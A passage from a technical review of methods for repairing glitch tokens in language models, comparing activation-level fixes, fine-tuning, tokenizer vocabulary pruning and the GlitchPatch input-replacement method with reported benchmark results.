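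The two groups' measurements of GlitchProber's side effects also differ. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Fan and colleagues found almost no change in MMLU, from 46.38 to 46.31. Zhang and colleagues found a drop from 45.3 to 41.7 in the same model. They also found drops from 31.5 to 30.1 on GSM8K and from 12.9% to 10.3% in the share of HumanEval programming problems solved at the first attempt. They describe the corrected model as comparable with the original, although it solved about a fifth fewer of the programming problems.

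### Effects on normal tokens

Tang and colleagues compared repairs on about 1.58 million normal tokens across ten models. After the repair, 382 of these tokens failed with GlitchProber and 713 with GlitchCleaner. The average failure rates per model were 0.024% and 0.046%, respectively.

These rates are tiny, but GlitchCleaner's should be zero, because a test prompt with only normal tokens should leave λ at 0 and the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues suggest that the branches may produce small activations on tokens they were not meant for, but this cannot happen if λ is exactly 0. Perhaps some test prompts contained a listed token besides the one under test, or their switch was less strict than the one in the original pseudocode.

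A second test measured how repairs affect a model's handling of the text around a glitch token. Tang and colleagues took 500 glitch tokens from each of three models, all repaired by at least one method, and placed each in a sentence of 40 to 60 tokens. They asked a question whose answer depended only on the normal words nearby. The unrepaired models answered 89.4% correctly. With GlitchCleaner this fell to 88.9%, as 12 right answers became wrong and 5 wrong ones became right. With GlitchProber it fell to 88.7%, as 16 became wrong and 5 became right.

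If answers were equally likely to flip either way, a split at least as uneven as GlitchCleaner's would turn up about 14% of the time, so it could easily be chance. For GlitchProber the figure is about 3%. Either repair does little harm when active in a single sentence. The test doesn't cover long documents, where GlitchCleaner's branches would act on thousands of normal tokens.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

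Full fine-tuning on glitch tokens is the obvious alternative to both repairs, but it did much more damage in one study than in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 repetition questions with their answers. The model's MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 22.9, slightly below the 25 expected from random guessing among four options. First-attempt success on the programming test fell from 12.9% to 0.9%.

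Fan and colleagues found a milder effect with their version. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.38 to 42.34, and the scores of Mistral, Qwen and Yi changed by less than 0.2 points. Arithmetic scores fell more, especially Gemma's, which dropped from 10.99 to 2.67 on GSM8K. The difference between the two studies suggests that much of the harm depends on how the training is done, for example the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Mixing ordinary text into the training set is a common way to limit such losses, but neither paper describes trying it.

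Neither paper gives a repair rate for fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows the drawbacks of fine-tuning but not how many glitch tokens it fixes, so it isn't enough to judge whether the repairs outweigh the drawbacks.

Fine-tuning has one advantage over GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner because it gives the glitch token's own row the gradients it missed, provided the embeddings are among the weights being trained. The other two methods leave that row unchanged and try to compensate more than halfway through the network. Fine-tuning damages other abilities because it also changes the model's other weights. A developer could avoid most of this by training only the damaged rows and freezing the rest of the model, as Dobler and colleagues did for new tokens.

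## Removing glitch tokens from the vocabulary

A developer who has a list of glitch tokens can change the tokenizer so that it stops producing them. BPE creates every token longer than its basic units through a merge rule. If the developer deletes the rule that produces "fortawesome", the tokenizer will split the word into smaller tokens, which the model may handle better. The weights and the user's text stay the same.

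### Deleting merge rules

Tang and colleagues tried removing glitch tokens from the vocabularies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They ran the repetition, spelling and length tests on every vocabulary entry, deleted the merge rule that produced each token that failed, and left the other rules in their original order. Then they tokenized every entry again with the remaining rules and repeated the tests.

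| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Regression rate | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than they started with. In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Llama has almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so breaking more than 7.6% of the normal ones would have outweighed the repairs.

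The damage comes from tokens that share merge rules. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The tokenizer might build the longer token like this (the smaller pieces are a guess):

1. "ra" and "structure" merge into "rastructure".
2. "Inf" and "rastructure" merge into "Infrastructure".

Deleting the first rule has the intended effect on text where "rastructure" is left over as a separate piece. But the second rule can no longer apply, because it needs "rastructure" as an input. "Infrastructure" now reaches the model as three tokens, and the model fails at least one of the tests on it. The embedding for "Infrastructure" is as good as before, but the tokenizer no longer produces that token.

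Tang and colleagues also deleted more rules per token. At depth 2 they also removed the rules that build the glitch token's two pieces, and at depth 3 they removed the rules that build the parts of those pieces too. In the example, depth 2 would remove the rule that builds "structure", which many other words need.

| Repair rate | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.82% | 33.14% | 37.84% |
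| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.73% | 44.23% | 38.61% |

The regression rate rose with each level of depth in both models, and the overall glitch rate got worse. The repair rate rose and fell with depth, and the depth with the highest repair rate in each model had the lowest in the other. A string that fails when split into one set of pieces may therefore pass when split into another. Tang and colleagues also left the merge rules unchanged and applied the same splits only where the glitch token itself appeared. This repaired about as many tokens and broke no normal ones.

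Removing fewer tokens would probably do less harm. About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens fail only the length task, and a developer who kept the merge rules for those tokens would break fewer words.

In some tokenizers, deleting a token's merge rule is also not enough to remove it. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in Llama 3's tokenizer called merge skipping. If a whole chunk of text, usually a word with the space before it, matches a vocabulary entry, the tokenizer outputs that entry without applying any merges. Deleting the merge rule for such a word changes nothing unless the developer also removes the vocabulary entry or turns the shortcut off. Leaving the shortcut on could protect normal words, since "Infrastructure" would still be a single token. Llama's high regression rate suggests that the experiment did not have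 this protection.

### Splitting tokens after the merges

It is safer to let the tokenizer apply all its merge rules and then split any unwanted token that remains. The tokenizer still forms "Infrastructure" as usual, and it splits "rastructure" only when that token is left over after merging.

Developers of machine translation systems have long removed rare tokens this way, and call it vocabulary trimming. Cognetta, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "Kentuc", which the tokenizer needs to build "Kentucky" but hardly ever outputs. They compared German-to-English models trained with trimmed and untrimmed vocabularies. Trimming the best vocabulary usually lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.2 to 0.3 points from 34.05. Trimming weaker vocabularies sometimes raised it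 by up to 0.4 points. Removing rare tokens therefore doesn't reliably help, even when the model trains on the new splits from the start.

LiteToken, a method from Sun and colleagues, removes merge residues from the vocabulary of a trained language model without retraining it. Merge residues are tokens that remain in the vocabulary only because BPE used them to build longer ones. LiteToken finds them by counting tokens in a large body of text, without testing the model.

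For each token *t*, the method calculates the ratio from the definition of a residue, R(t) = F1 / (F1 + F2), which is low when *t* mostly ends up inside longer tokens. It then measures how varied the token's neighbours are on each side:

S_left(t) = −Σ p(v before t) log p(v before t)

S_right(t) = −Σ p(v after t) log p(v after t)

S(t) = the smaller of S_left(t) and S_right(t)

Each sum covers all tokens *v* in the vocabulary, and p(v after t) is the share of occurrences of *t* that are immediately followed by *v*. LiteToken removes *t* if both R(t) and S(t) are at or below set thresholds.

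Suppose " democr" is followed by "atically" 90% of the time and by one other token the rest of the time. Its right-hand entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.33, while a token with 200 equally common successors would score 5.3. The method uses the smaller of the left-hand and right-hand entropies because a residue's neighbours are often restricted on only one side. For example, very few pieces can follow " democr", although almost any word can come before it.

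Sun and colleagues applied this method to six tokenizers, using about 171 billion tokens of English web text. Among tokens made up entirely of ASCII characters, it flagged between 4.07% (BLOOM) and 10.36% (Gemma 3), so the shares of the full vocabularies are smaller. In Qwen's tokenizer, the ratio alone flagged 7,216 tokens, and adding the entropy condition cut this to 4,784.

To process a text, LiteToken first runs the original tokenizer. It then splits each residue into the pieces that formed it, and keeps splitting until no residues are left. Finally, it applies the remaining merge rules again, which can join the fragments in a better way:

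| Text | Original tokens | After splitting | After merging again |
|---|---|---|---|
| " corruptions" | " cor", "ruptions" | " cor", "ru", "ption", "s" | " corruption", "s" |
| " democratically" | " democr", "atically" | " dem", "oc", "r", "atic", "ally" | " democratic", "ally" |

In the tokenizers of Llama 3 and the GPT family, the same token can form from different pairs of pieces. LiteToken therefore splits each occurrence into the pieces that formed it.

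The method also removes the residues' output rows, so the model can no longer generate them. It does not merge fragments again during generation, because that would change tokens the model has already processed and invalidate its stored calculations for them.

### What LiteToken does for the model's answers

LiteToken makes little difference on ordinary text. On SQuAD, which tests question answering about a given passage, the F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) fell from 0.833 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.806 to 0.804 for Llama-3.1-8B. On web text, Qwen3-8B's sequences became about 1.5% longer. The final merging step removed only about a fifth of the tokens that splitting had added.

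Sun and colleagues expected a larger benefit on misspelled text, where residues are more common. They altered 10,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset so that each contained a residue. For example, the tokenizer splits the misspelling "asssembly" into "ass" and the rare token "sembly". The table gives F1 scores in percentage points. The scores for clean questions are the sums of the other two columns.

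| Model and tokenizer | Clean questions | Misspelled questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiteToken | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B, LiteToken | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

LiteToken more than halves the drop in score caused by misspelling in both models, but part of that improvement comes from worse answers to clean questions. For Qwen3-8B, the drop shrank by 0.96 points, 0.50 from better answers to misspelled questions and 0.46 from worse answers to clean ones. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose by 0.18 points on misspelled questions and fell by 0.51 on clean ones. The gains are larger than the reported margins of error (0.03 points or less), but a user who rarely makes typing errors might be slightly better off with the original tokenizer. Every misspelling in the test also produced a residue,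 which many real typing errors would not.

Sun and colleagues studied only English and left all tokens with non-ASCII characters in the vocabulary. They also report the ratio threshold inconsistently. For Qwen, DeepSeek and BLOOM, it is 0.15 in one passage and 0.25 in others. For Llama 3, GPT and Gemma 3, it is 0.05 in the description of the main experiment and 0.15 in the section that compares thresholds. They found that the choice of threshold had little effect on SQuAD scores, but anyone who wants to reproduce the list of removed tokens has to guess which values they used.

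LiteToken does not fully repair glitch tokens, because residues and glitch tokens only partly overlap. A junk username that is not part of any longer token has a ratio of 1 whenever it appears, so LiteToken keeps it even if the model handles it badly. The experiments also do not test whether the model can repeat or spell the strings whose tokens LiteToken removes. A developer could instead apply the same split-and-merge procedure to a detector's list, and "Infrastructure" would be safe.

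### Pruning in merge order

LiteToken changes how the tokenizer encodes text, so the serving software needs extra code. Developers who would rather have a smaller vocabulary in a standard tokenizer file have to delete vocabulary entries and merge rules permanently, which can again make normal tokens unreachable. Two recent methods avoid this problem, although both aim to save memory or make room for new tokens, not to repair glitch tokens.

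Purason and colleagues remove only leaves, which are tokens that no other token needs as an ingredient. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each token occurs in text from the languages or subjects that the model has to handle.
2. Remove the rarest leaf and the merge rule that produces it.
3. Check the two pieces that formed it. If no remaining token needs a piece, that piece becomes a leaf too.
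4. Repeat until the vocabulary is small enough.

Leaf-based pruning never removes the basic units, so the tokenizer can still encode any text it could before. In one experiment, Purason and colleagues replaced 32,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary with Estonian ones. Simply removing the rarest tokens left 2,309 tokens in the new vocabulary that merges could not produce, while leaf-based pruning left none.

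They also found that Llama-3.1-8B could lose 80,000 of its roughly 128,000 tokens with no noticeable decline on English and Estonian tasks. As they removed more tokens, performance declined on translation before it declined on multiple-choice questions. This shows that a model can do without tokens its users don't need, but not that removing them helps it handle rare strings.

Leaf-based pruning can safely remove a glitch token at the end of a merge chain, such as a complete username, but not one in the middle. For example, "rastructure" cannot become a leaf until "Infrastructure" and every other token built from it have been removed.

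Developers who adapt a model to one language often keep only the tokens that appear in a sample of that language and remove the rest. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) did this for 22 languages and four families of BPE tokenizer. A median of 828 kept tokens, or 5%, became unreachable, meaning the tokenizer could no longer produce them, because the smaller tokens that merge to form them were missing.

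The usual check misses this problem because it counts only the tokens in new text whose own rows are missing. For German text and Qwen's tokenizer, the check gave 2.4%, but the trimmed tokenizer failed to reproduce 7.1% of the original tokens. Across all settings with a measurable rate, the true figure was typically 1.9 times the check's figure.

Singkul's solution, merge closure, adds the two tokens that merge to form each kept token, then repeats this for the added tokens until none are missing. For example, a vocabulary that keeps "Infrastructure" must also keep "rastructure". Closure typically added 5.9% more rows and reduced the true rate to 0.94 times the checked rate.

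Singkul also measured how much the changed splits affect prediction in six models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. In five of them, each additional 1% of tokens that the trimmed tokenizer failed to reproduce raised bits per character, a measure of prediction error, by about 2.5%. Most tokens in such text are presumably sound, so this roughly indicates how much splitting normal tokens harms prediction. Splitting a damaged token could instead improve it.

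Merge closure protects "Infrastructure" by keeping "rastructure" in the vocabulary, along with its damaged embedding. If a text contains "rastructure" as a separate piece, the model still receives that embedding. To protect the word and avoid the glitch, the tokenizer must use "rastructure" as a merge step without ever passing it to the model.

### Preventing the problem before training

A developer building a new tokenizer can design it this way from the start, so the model never has an embedding row for these intermediate steps. Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call such steps scaffold tokens in *Scaffold-BPE*. Their example is "zona", which mostly occurs as part of "Arizona".

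Scaffold-BPE identifies these tokens while learning the merge rules. Suppose "zona" occurs 10,000 times and the next merge turns 9,900 of those into "Arizona" (invented figures). If the most frequent pair still waiting to merge occurs 500 times, the 100 remaining separate uses of "zona" are too few to keep it in the vocabulary. The method marks it as a scaffold token and gives its place to another token. Because "zona" goes back into the queue of candidates, it can return to the vocabulary later.

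The tokenizer can still use "zona" to build "Arizona" when encoding text. If "zona" is left over at the end, the tokenizer splits it into "zon" and "a". According to Lian and colleagues, scaffold tokens such as "zona" make up about 6% of a 32,000-token vocabulary.

They also trained language models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters from scratch to see whether the change helped. They trained each size on 100 billion tokens, once with standard BPE and once with Scaffold-BPE. With Scaffold-BPE, the largest model scored 2.08 percentage points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 2.90 points higher on OpenBookQA, a science test. The smallest model gained 1.88 and 1.70 points on the same tests.

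This is better evidence about model behaviour than a shorter token sequence would be, but it does not isolate the effect on rare tokens. The freed vocabulary slots went to more frequent tokens, which could improve scores even if scaffold tokens had never caused an error. Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text differed slightly between them.

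*BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) introduces Picky BPE, which removes intermediate tokens while it builds the vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues report that the method eliminates under-trained tokens without reducing performance on other tasks, and in several cases improves it.

Shao (2026), in *Pruned BPE*, makes the decision after the merges are complete:

1. Train a standard BPE tokenizer to the intended vocabulary size.
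2. Count how often each token appears in the fully encoded training text. Shao calls this its final exposure.
3. Continue learning merges until enough tokens have an exposure above a chosen threshold to fill the vocabulary.
4. Keep the rarer tokens as internal merge steps, with no embedding row in the model.

During encoding, the tokenizer applies all the merge rules in their original order, so an internal token such as "vironment" can still help to build "environment". If an internal token remains at the end, the tokenizer splits it until every piece has a row in the model.

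Scaffold-BPE's decisions during training affect which tokens it creates later. Pruned BPE waits until training ends to remove tokens, which leaves the standard merge sequence intact. A developer can therefore try another threshold without repeating the training, provided that it produced enough candidates.

At the highest threshold Shao tested, there were 2.2 to 2.9 internal tokens for every 100 learned tokens in the vocabulary. Encoding the training text took about 0.27% to 0.36% fewer tokens than with a standard vocabulary of the same size. Most of this reduction remained when Shao ignored the merge rules and encoded the text with the fewest possible tokens from each vocabulary, so the reduction comes mainly from a better choice of tokens.

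These results cover only token counts. Shao did not train a language model, so the effect on answers, copying and spelling is unknown. The vocabularies were also small, with 8,000 to 18,000 tokens, compared with 128,256 in Llama 3.1.

Making a token internal doesn't guarantee that the model will understand its string. The Chinese characters 尴 and 尬 appear almost always together, in the word 尴尬 ("awkward"), so Pruned BPE made each one internal. If a user asks about one character alone, the model receives it as byte fragments. Those fragments get plenty of training from other characters, but the model may rarely have seen this combination.

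Pruned BPE also might not have kept " SolidGoldMagikarp" out of a vocabulary. It measures exposure in the text used to build the tokenizer, where a forum username may be far more common than in the model's training data. To catch such tokens, developers would have to count exposure in the training data and repeat the count whenever they change that data.

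## Replacing a glitch token with other tokens at input

Deleting a merge rule changes how the tokenizer splits every text, which is why it broke so many normal words. A developer can instead leave the tokenizer unchanged and edit its output. If the output contains the ID of the glitch token "rastructure", a small program replaces it with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same letters, such as "ra" and "structure". The model then processes the same text using embedding rows that work. This helps only if the model can process a word split into pieces that its tokenizer would not normally produce.

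### Why models can read unusual splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks without training them further. They split the questions either by choosing at random among all the ways of breaking the canonical tokens into smaller ones, or by making every character a separate token. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

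| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how much performance the models kept, because 11 of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. On one set of science questions, Llama's score fell from 76.2 to 62.1 with random splits, so it kept 81% of its score, or about 72% after subtracting the 25 points that guessing among four options would earn. But the test is much harsher than a repair, which changes one token and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The losses grew as the pieces got smaller.

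A model can perform better with a split other than the canonical one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models can read a word spelled with other tokens because their early layers already assemble words from pieces. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters and searched the hidden states for the original tokens. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. They recovered up to 96.8% of the original tokens from a single layer of Gemma 2 9B.

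To test whether the model needs these rebuilt tokens, they removed the component of the hidden states that pointed towards each one. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but barely changed when it started in the late layers. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy.

Rebuilding a token late in the network seems to help little. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens but lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% and lost 2.3 points. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens could be recovered in the early layers.

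The words in these experiments had normal embeddings, which glitch tokens often lack. After a replacement, the model has to process the string like any other multi-token word. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B represents real multi-token words differently from nonsense words made by shuffling similar tokens. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 89% accuracy from the hidden state at the last token. Replacement is therefore more promising for a fragment of a known word than for an obscure username.

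More direct evidence comes from *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024), which examined tokens that hold only part of a character. Unusual pairs of these tokens often led models to hallucinate. When Llama 3.1 received the same phrases in a different tokenization, it hallucinated 90% less often.

### Where the tolerance weakens

Chat training greatly affects how well a model answers a prompt split into characters. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 such a prompt, the answers were barely readable, with words such as "haviin" and "hoome". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still recognize strangely split words, repeating them correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% after chat training.

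Both versions, however, seem to treat an unusually split word as a misspelling. When asked to pick out a real misspelling from a pair that also contained a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way, the base version was right 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model continues in the style of the text and so reproduces its apparent mistakes, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

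Language matters too. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks:

| Model | Average loss, random splits | Average loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 21% |

English was among the most stable languages. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

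Random splits make the text longer, and the extra length could itself do the harm. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this with splits of almost the same length as the canonical one. They concluded that the gap largely persists, but their figures suggest a more moderate conclusion. On science questions in 24 languages, Qwen3-8B lost 6.5 points on average with unrestricted random splits, but 2.8 when the text grew by at most 5%. Under that limit, it lost 0.1 points in English, 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. Limiting the length probably also leaves more of the original tokens intact, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer text from the effect of changed tokens.

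Training on unusual splits didn't close the gap with canonical text. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, each in 30 versions with varied splits. The model's score on random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8, but its score on canonical text rose by about as much, so the relative loss from random splits stayed near 8.6%.

The effect also depends on the type of answer. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) split Qwen2-7B's prompts into single characters. Its accuracy on science questions fell only from 86.9% to 86.0%, but its Czech-to-English translation score fell from 0.685 to 0.520, and a measure of how closely its open-ended writing resembles human text fell from 0.904 to 0.399. Splitting the text into few, long tokens did little harm, even when the splits ignored the merge rules. A replacement made of long pieces is therefore probably safer than one made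 of single characters.

### Finding the possible replacements

GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' input repair, searches in advance for a good replacement for each glitch token and stores it in a table. It first lists the sequences of normal tokens that produce the same bytes as the glitch token.

GlitchPatch finds possible replacements for a glitch token by building a graph from its bytes. For "rastructure", the graph has twelve points, one before each of the eleven letters and one after the last. An arrow connects two points if a normal token spells the letters between them. Every route along the arrows from the first point to the last is a possible replacement. Because the graph is built from bytes, the procedure also covers other scripts.

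A vocabulary containing every possible piece of the word would allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 routes, but real vocabularies allow far fewer. In Qwen3.8-27B, about 70% of glitch tokens have between one and ten routes, 5% have more than 50, and 5% have none.

The routes use only normal tokens, so GlitchPatch never replaces one glitch token with another. The routes also don't have to follow the merge rules, so "rast" followed by "ructure" is valid if both are normal tokens, even if BPE never joins those two.

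Testing every route thoroughly would take too long, so GlitchPatch ranks them with a cheaper score. It gives the model three short test prompts for each piece *v*, and f(v) is the share that the model fails. It does the same for each pair of neighbouring pieces, because two pieces can work separately but fail together. With the default weights, the score of a route *p* is

J(p) = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 Δ

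The first sum covers the pieces, the second covers the neighbouring pairs, and Δ is the number of tokens that the replacement adds. Lower is better. Here are two routes with invented failure rates:

| Route | Failures, pieces | Failures, pairs | Δ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ra", "structure" | 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.52 |
| "ra", "struct", "ure" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 2 | 0.21 |

The longer route ranks first because its pieces are more reliable. GlitchPatch keeps the eight routes with the lowest scores and ignores any that would add more than eight tokens. On three models, the ranking by J correlated with the ranking from the full tests at 0.68 to 0.72, so it is useful for filtering routes but can misrank them.

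### Choosing the best replacement

GlitchPatch then tries each remaining route in complete prompts. It starts with three tests, one each for repeating, spelling and counting, and discards any route that fails one of them.

The survivors face twelve selection probes, four for each skill. These ask the model, for example, to extract the string from a sentence, spell it backwards or decide which of two strings is longer. The model also answers the same probes with the original glitch token in place, and m₊ is the number it passes that way. The utility of replacing a glitch token *g* with route *p* is

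U(g, p) = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of probes that failed with the original token and now pass, and N_reg is the number that passed before and now fail. The last term is a small penalty for extra length. GlitchPatch picks the route with the highest utility if that utility is above 0.05.

Suppose the model passes five of the twelve probes with the original "rastructure" and fails seven. The counts below are invented:

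| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes fixed | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Probes broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens added | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 0.5000 | 0.5833 | 0.4167 |
| Regression penalty | 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |
| Length cost | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Utility | 0.4975 | 0.1783 | 0.0142 |

Routes A and B both reach eleven passes out of twelve, but A is clearly the better choice because it breaks nothing. Route C raises passes from five to nine, yet GlitchPatch would reject it even if it were the only candidate.

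The length penalty is at most 0.02, so it mostly matters when routes have nearly equal scores. Fixing one probe adds 0.083 to a route's score, so a route that breaks nothing passes the threshold if it fixes even one. With the default settings, the threshold excludes only routes that fix nothing and routes that break something.

A broken probe counts more heavily against a replacement when the original token passed fewer probes. With five original passes, one broken probe cancels almost five fixed ones. With only one or two, no number of fixed probes can offset a broken one, so the most badly damaged tokens need a replacement that breaks none. If the original token fails all twelve probes, m₊ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. GlitchPatch skips such a token and leaves it unrepaired, although a replacement could not break any of these probes.

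### Confirming the rule and using it

The winning route must also pass four calibration probes, which are prompts that weren't used to choose it. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because trying more routes would give weak ones more chances to pass by luck. For example, if eight bad routes each had an independent 10% chance of passing all four probes, the chance that at least one would pass is 57%.

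The reported repair rate comes from the final test, which again uses different wording but covers the same three skills. A high rate therefore shows that a replacement works for new prompts, but does not show that it works for new kinds of task.

When a user sends a prompt, the repair is a simple lookup:

1. The original tokenizer converts the text to IDs as usual.
2. GlitchPatch looks up each ID in the table.
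3. If the table has a rule for an ID, GlitchPatch puts the replacement IDs in its place. All other IDs stay as they are, including those of glitch tokens without a rule.
4. The model receives the new list.

The lookup happens after all the merges, so "Infrastructure" remains a single token and only a leftover "rastructure" changes.

When a glitch token holds only part of a character, GlitchPatch also checks that the replacement and the neighbouring tokens together still decode to the same text.

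### How many tokens it repairs

Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on every glitch token in ten models:

| Model | Glitch tokens | Repair rate | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15,878 | 91.0% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36,045 | 89.0% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,040 | 85.5% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
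| Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 85.0% | 17.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 20,426 | 84.5% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35,261 | 83.5% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20,444 | 83.0% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 6,240 | 81.5% | 19.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48,287 | 80.5% | 18.4% | 3.6% |

Tang and colleagues chose the weights on Qwen3.8-27B and used them for all ten models, so the results for the other nine don't come from tuning on those models. The larger Llama and the larger Gemma each did better than the smaller model in the same family, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that stronger models handle unusual splits better. All ten models used chat templates, so the repair rates are little evidence of how well the method works on base models. Tang and colleagues don't report repair rates by language, though Ghosh and Jyothi's results suggest the rates would differ.

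The repair also works on harder failures. Among tokens that the model could not repeat, the average repair rate is still 82.2%.

Length failures are easier to repair. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B imply that at least 91% of the tokens that failed only the length task passed all three tasks after replacement. Their embeddings may not have been faulty, though, because smaller pieces also help models count letters in ordinary text. When Zheng and colleagues split Llama 3.1 8B's prompts into single characters, its accuracy at counting a given letter rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

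Most of the benefit comes from searching for a replacement instead of applying one fixed rule. Tang and colleagues compared several versions on Qwen3.8-27B, all of which changed only the glitch tokens:

| How each replacement was chosen | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| Single characters or bytes, at most eight added tokens | 35.4% |
| The two pieces that merged to form the token | 41.9% |
| Single characters or bytes, no limit | 51.3% |
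| Search among pieces from the token's merge history | 73.8% |
| Search of the whole vocabulary, ranked by J alone | 85.3% |
| Full method | 87.5% |

Undoing the last merge repaired 38% to 44% of glitch tokens across three models. The rate is low partly because this rule keeps a piece even if it is itself a glitch token. The increase from 41.9% to 73.8% therefore probably comes from both testing candidates and using only normal tokens. Allowing pieces from outside the merge history added another 13.7 points.

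Using more candidates per token raised the repair rate, but with little gain beyond eight. The full method repaired 71.8% with one candidate, 82.9% with four and 87.5% with eight. Sixteen candidates repaired 87.9% but took nearly twice as much work as eight. Ignoring how well neighbouring pieces work together lowered the rate to 81.7%.

J alone repaired 85.3%, far more than the full method with a single candidate, probably because the full method's tests reject many routes that would have passed the final test. With eight candidates to choose from, those tests add only 2.2 points to the repair rate. They are probably most useful for avoiding replacements that disrupt something the model could already do.

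### What stays broken

In Qwen3.8-27B, 3,681 of the 29,451 glitch tokens remained broken, for the following reasons:

| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No alternative route | 5.0% |
| No candidate with high enough utility | about 5.6% |
| The rule failed the final test | about 1.7% |
| The original token failed all twelve selection probes | about 0.1% |
| The chosen route failed calibration | about 0.1% |

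The tokens without a route are mostly single bytes or other short units that no smaller normal tokens can replace, so they would need a repair inside the model. Among the tokens with routes, the repair rate rose from 85.4% for those with one to three routes to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

For the 5.6%, the best candidate had a utility above zero but no higher than 0.05. By the arithmetic above, each fixed some probes and broke at least one. A developer can accept these candidates by lowering the threshold to zero, which raises the repair rate from 87.5% to 90.2%. But only about half of the extra rules pass the final test, compared with 98% of those accepted at the default threshold. The default threshold therefore excludes roughly 800 working repairs and a similar number of rules that don't work.

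GlitchPatch also does not fix failures in writing a token, because its table changes the IDs in the prompt and leaves the output row unchanged. A model that rarely gives "rastructure" a high enough score to write it as one token will still rarely do so.

When the output row does work, the model can generate the glitch token itself. Zheng and colleagues found that models write canonical tokens even after a prompt full of unusual splits, so a model that has just read "ra" and "structure" may write "rastructure" as a single token. That ID doesn't pass through the replacement table, so the model reads the damaged embedding for the rest of its answer.

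### What zero regression covers

None of the roughly 1.58 million normal tokens failed after the repair. The design ensures this because the table has no entries for normal tokens, so a test prompt made up of them gives the model the same IDs as before, and the model gives the same answer. The test can therefore reveal a mistake in the software but not a weakness in the method.

The guarantee no longer holds once a rule replaces a glitch token. The extra tokens shift all later ones to new positions, and the later tokens attend to different content. When Tang and colleagues asked their 1,500 questions about the normal words near a glitch token, GlitchPatch corrected six wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong. These side effects are small enough to be due to chance, but the method does not guarantee that there are none.

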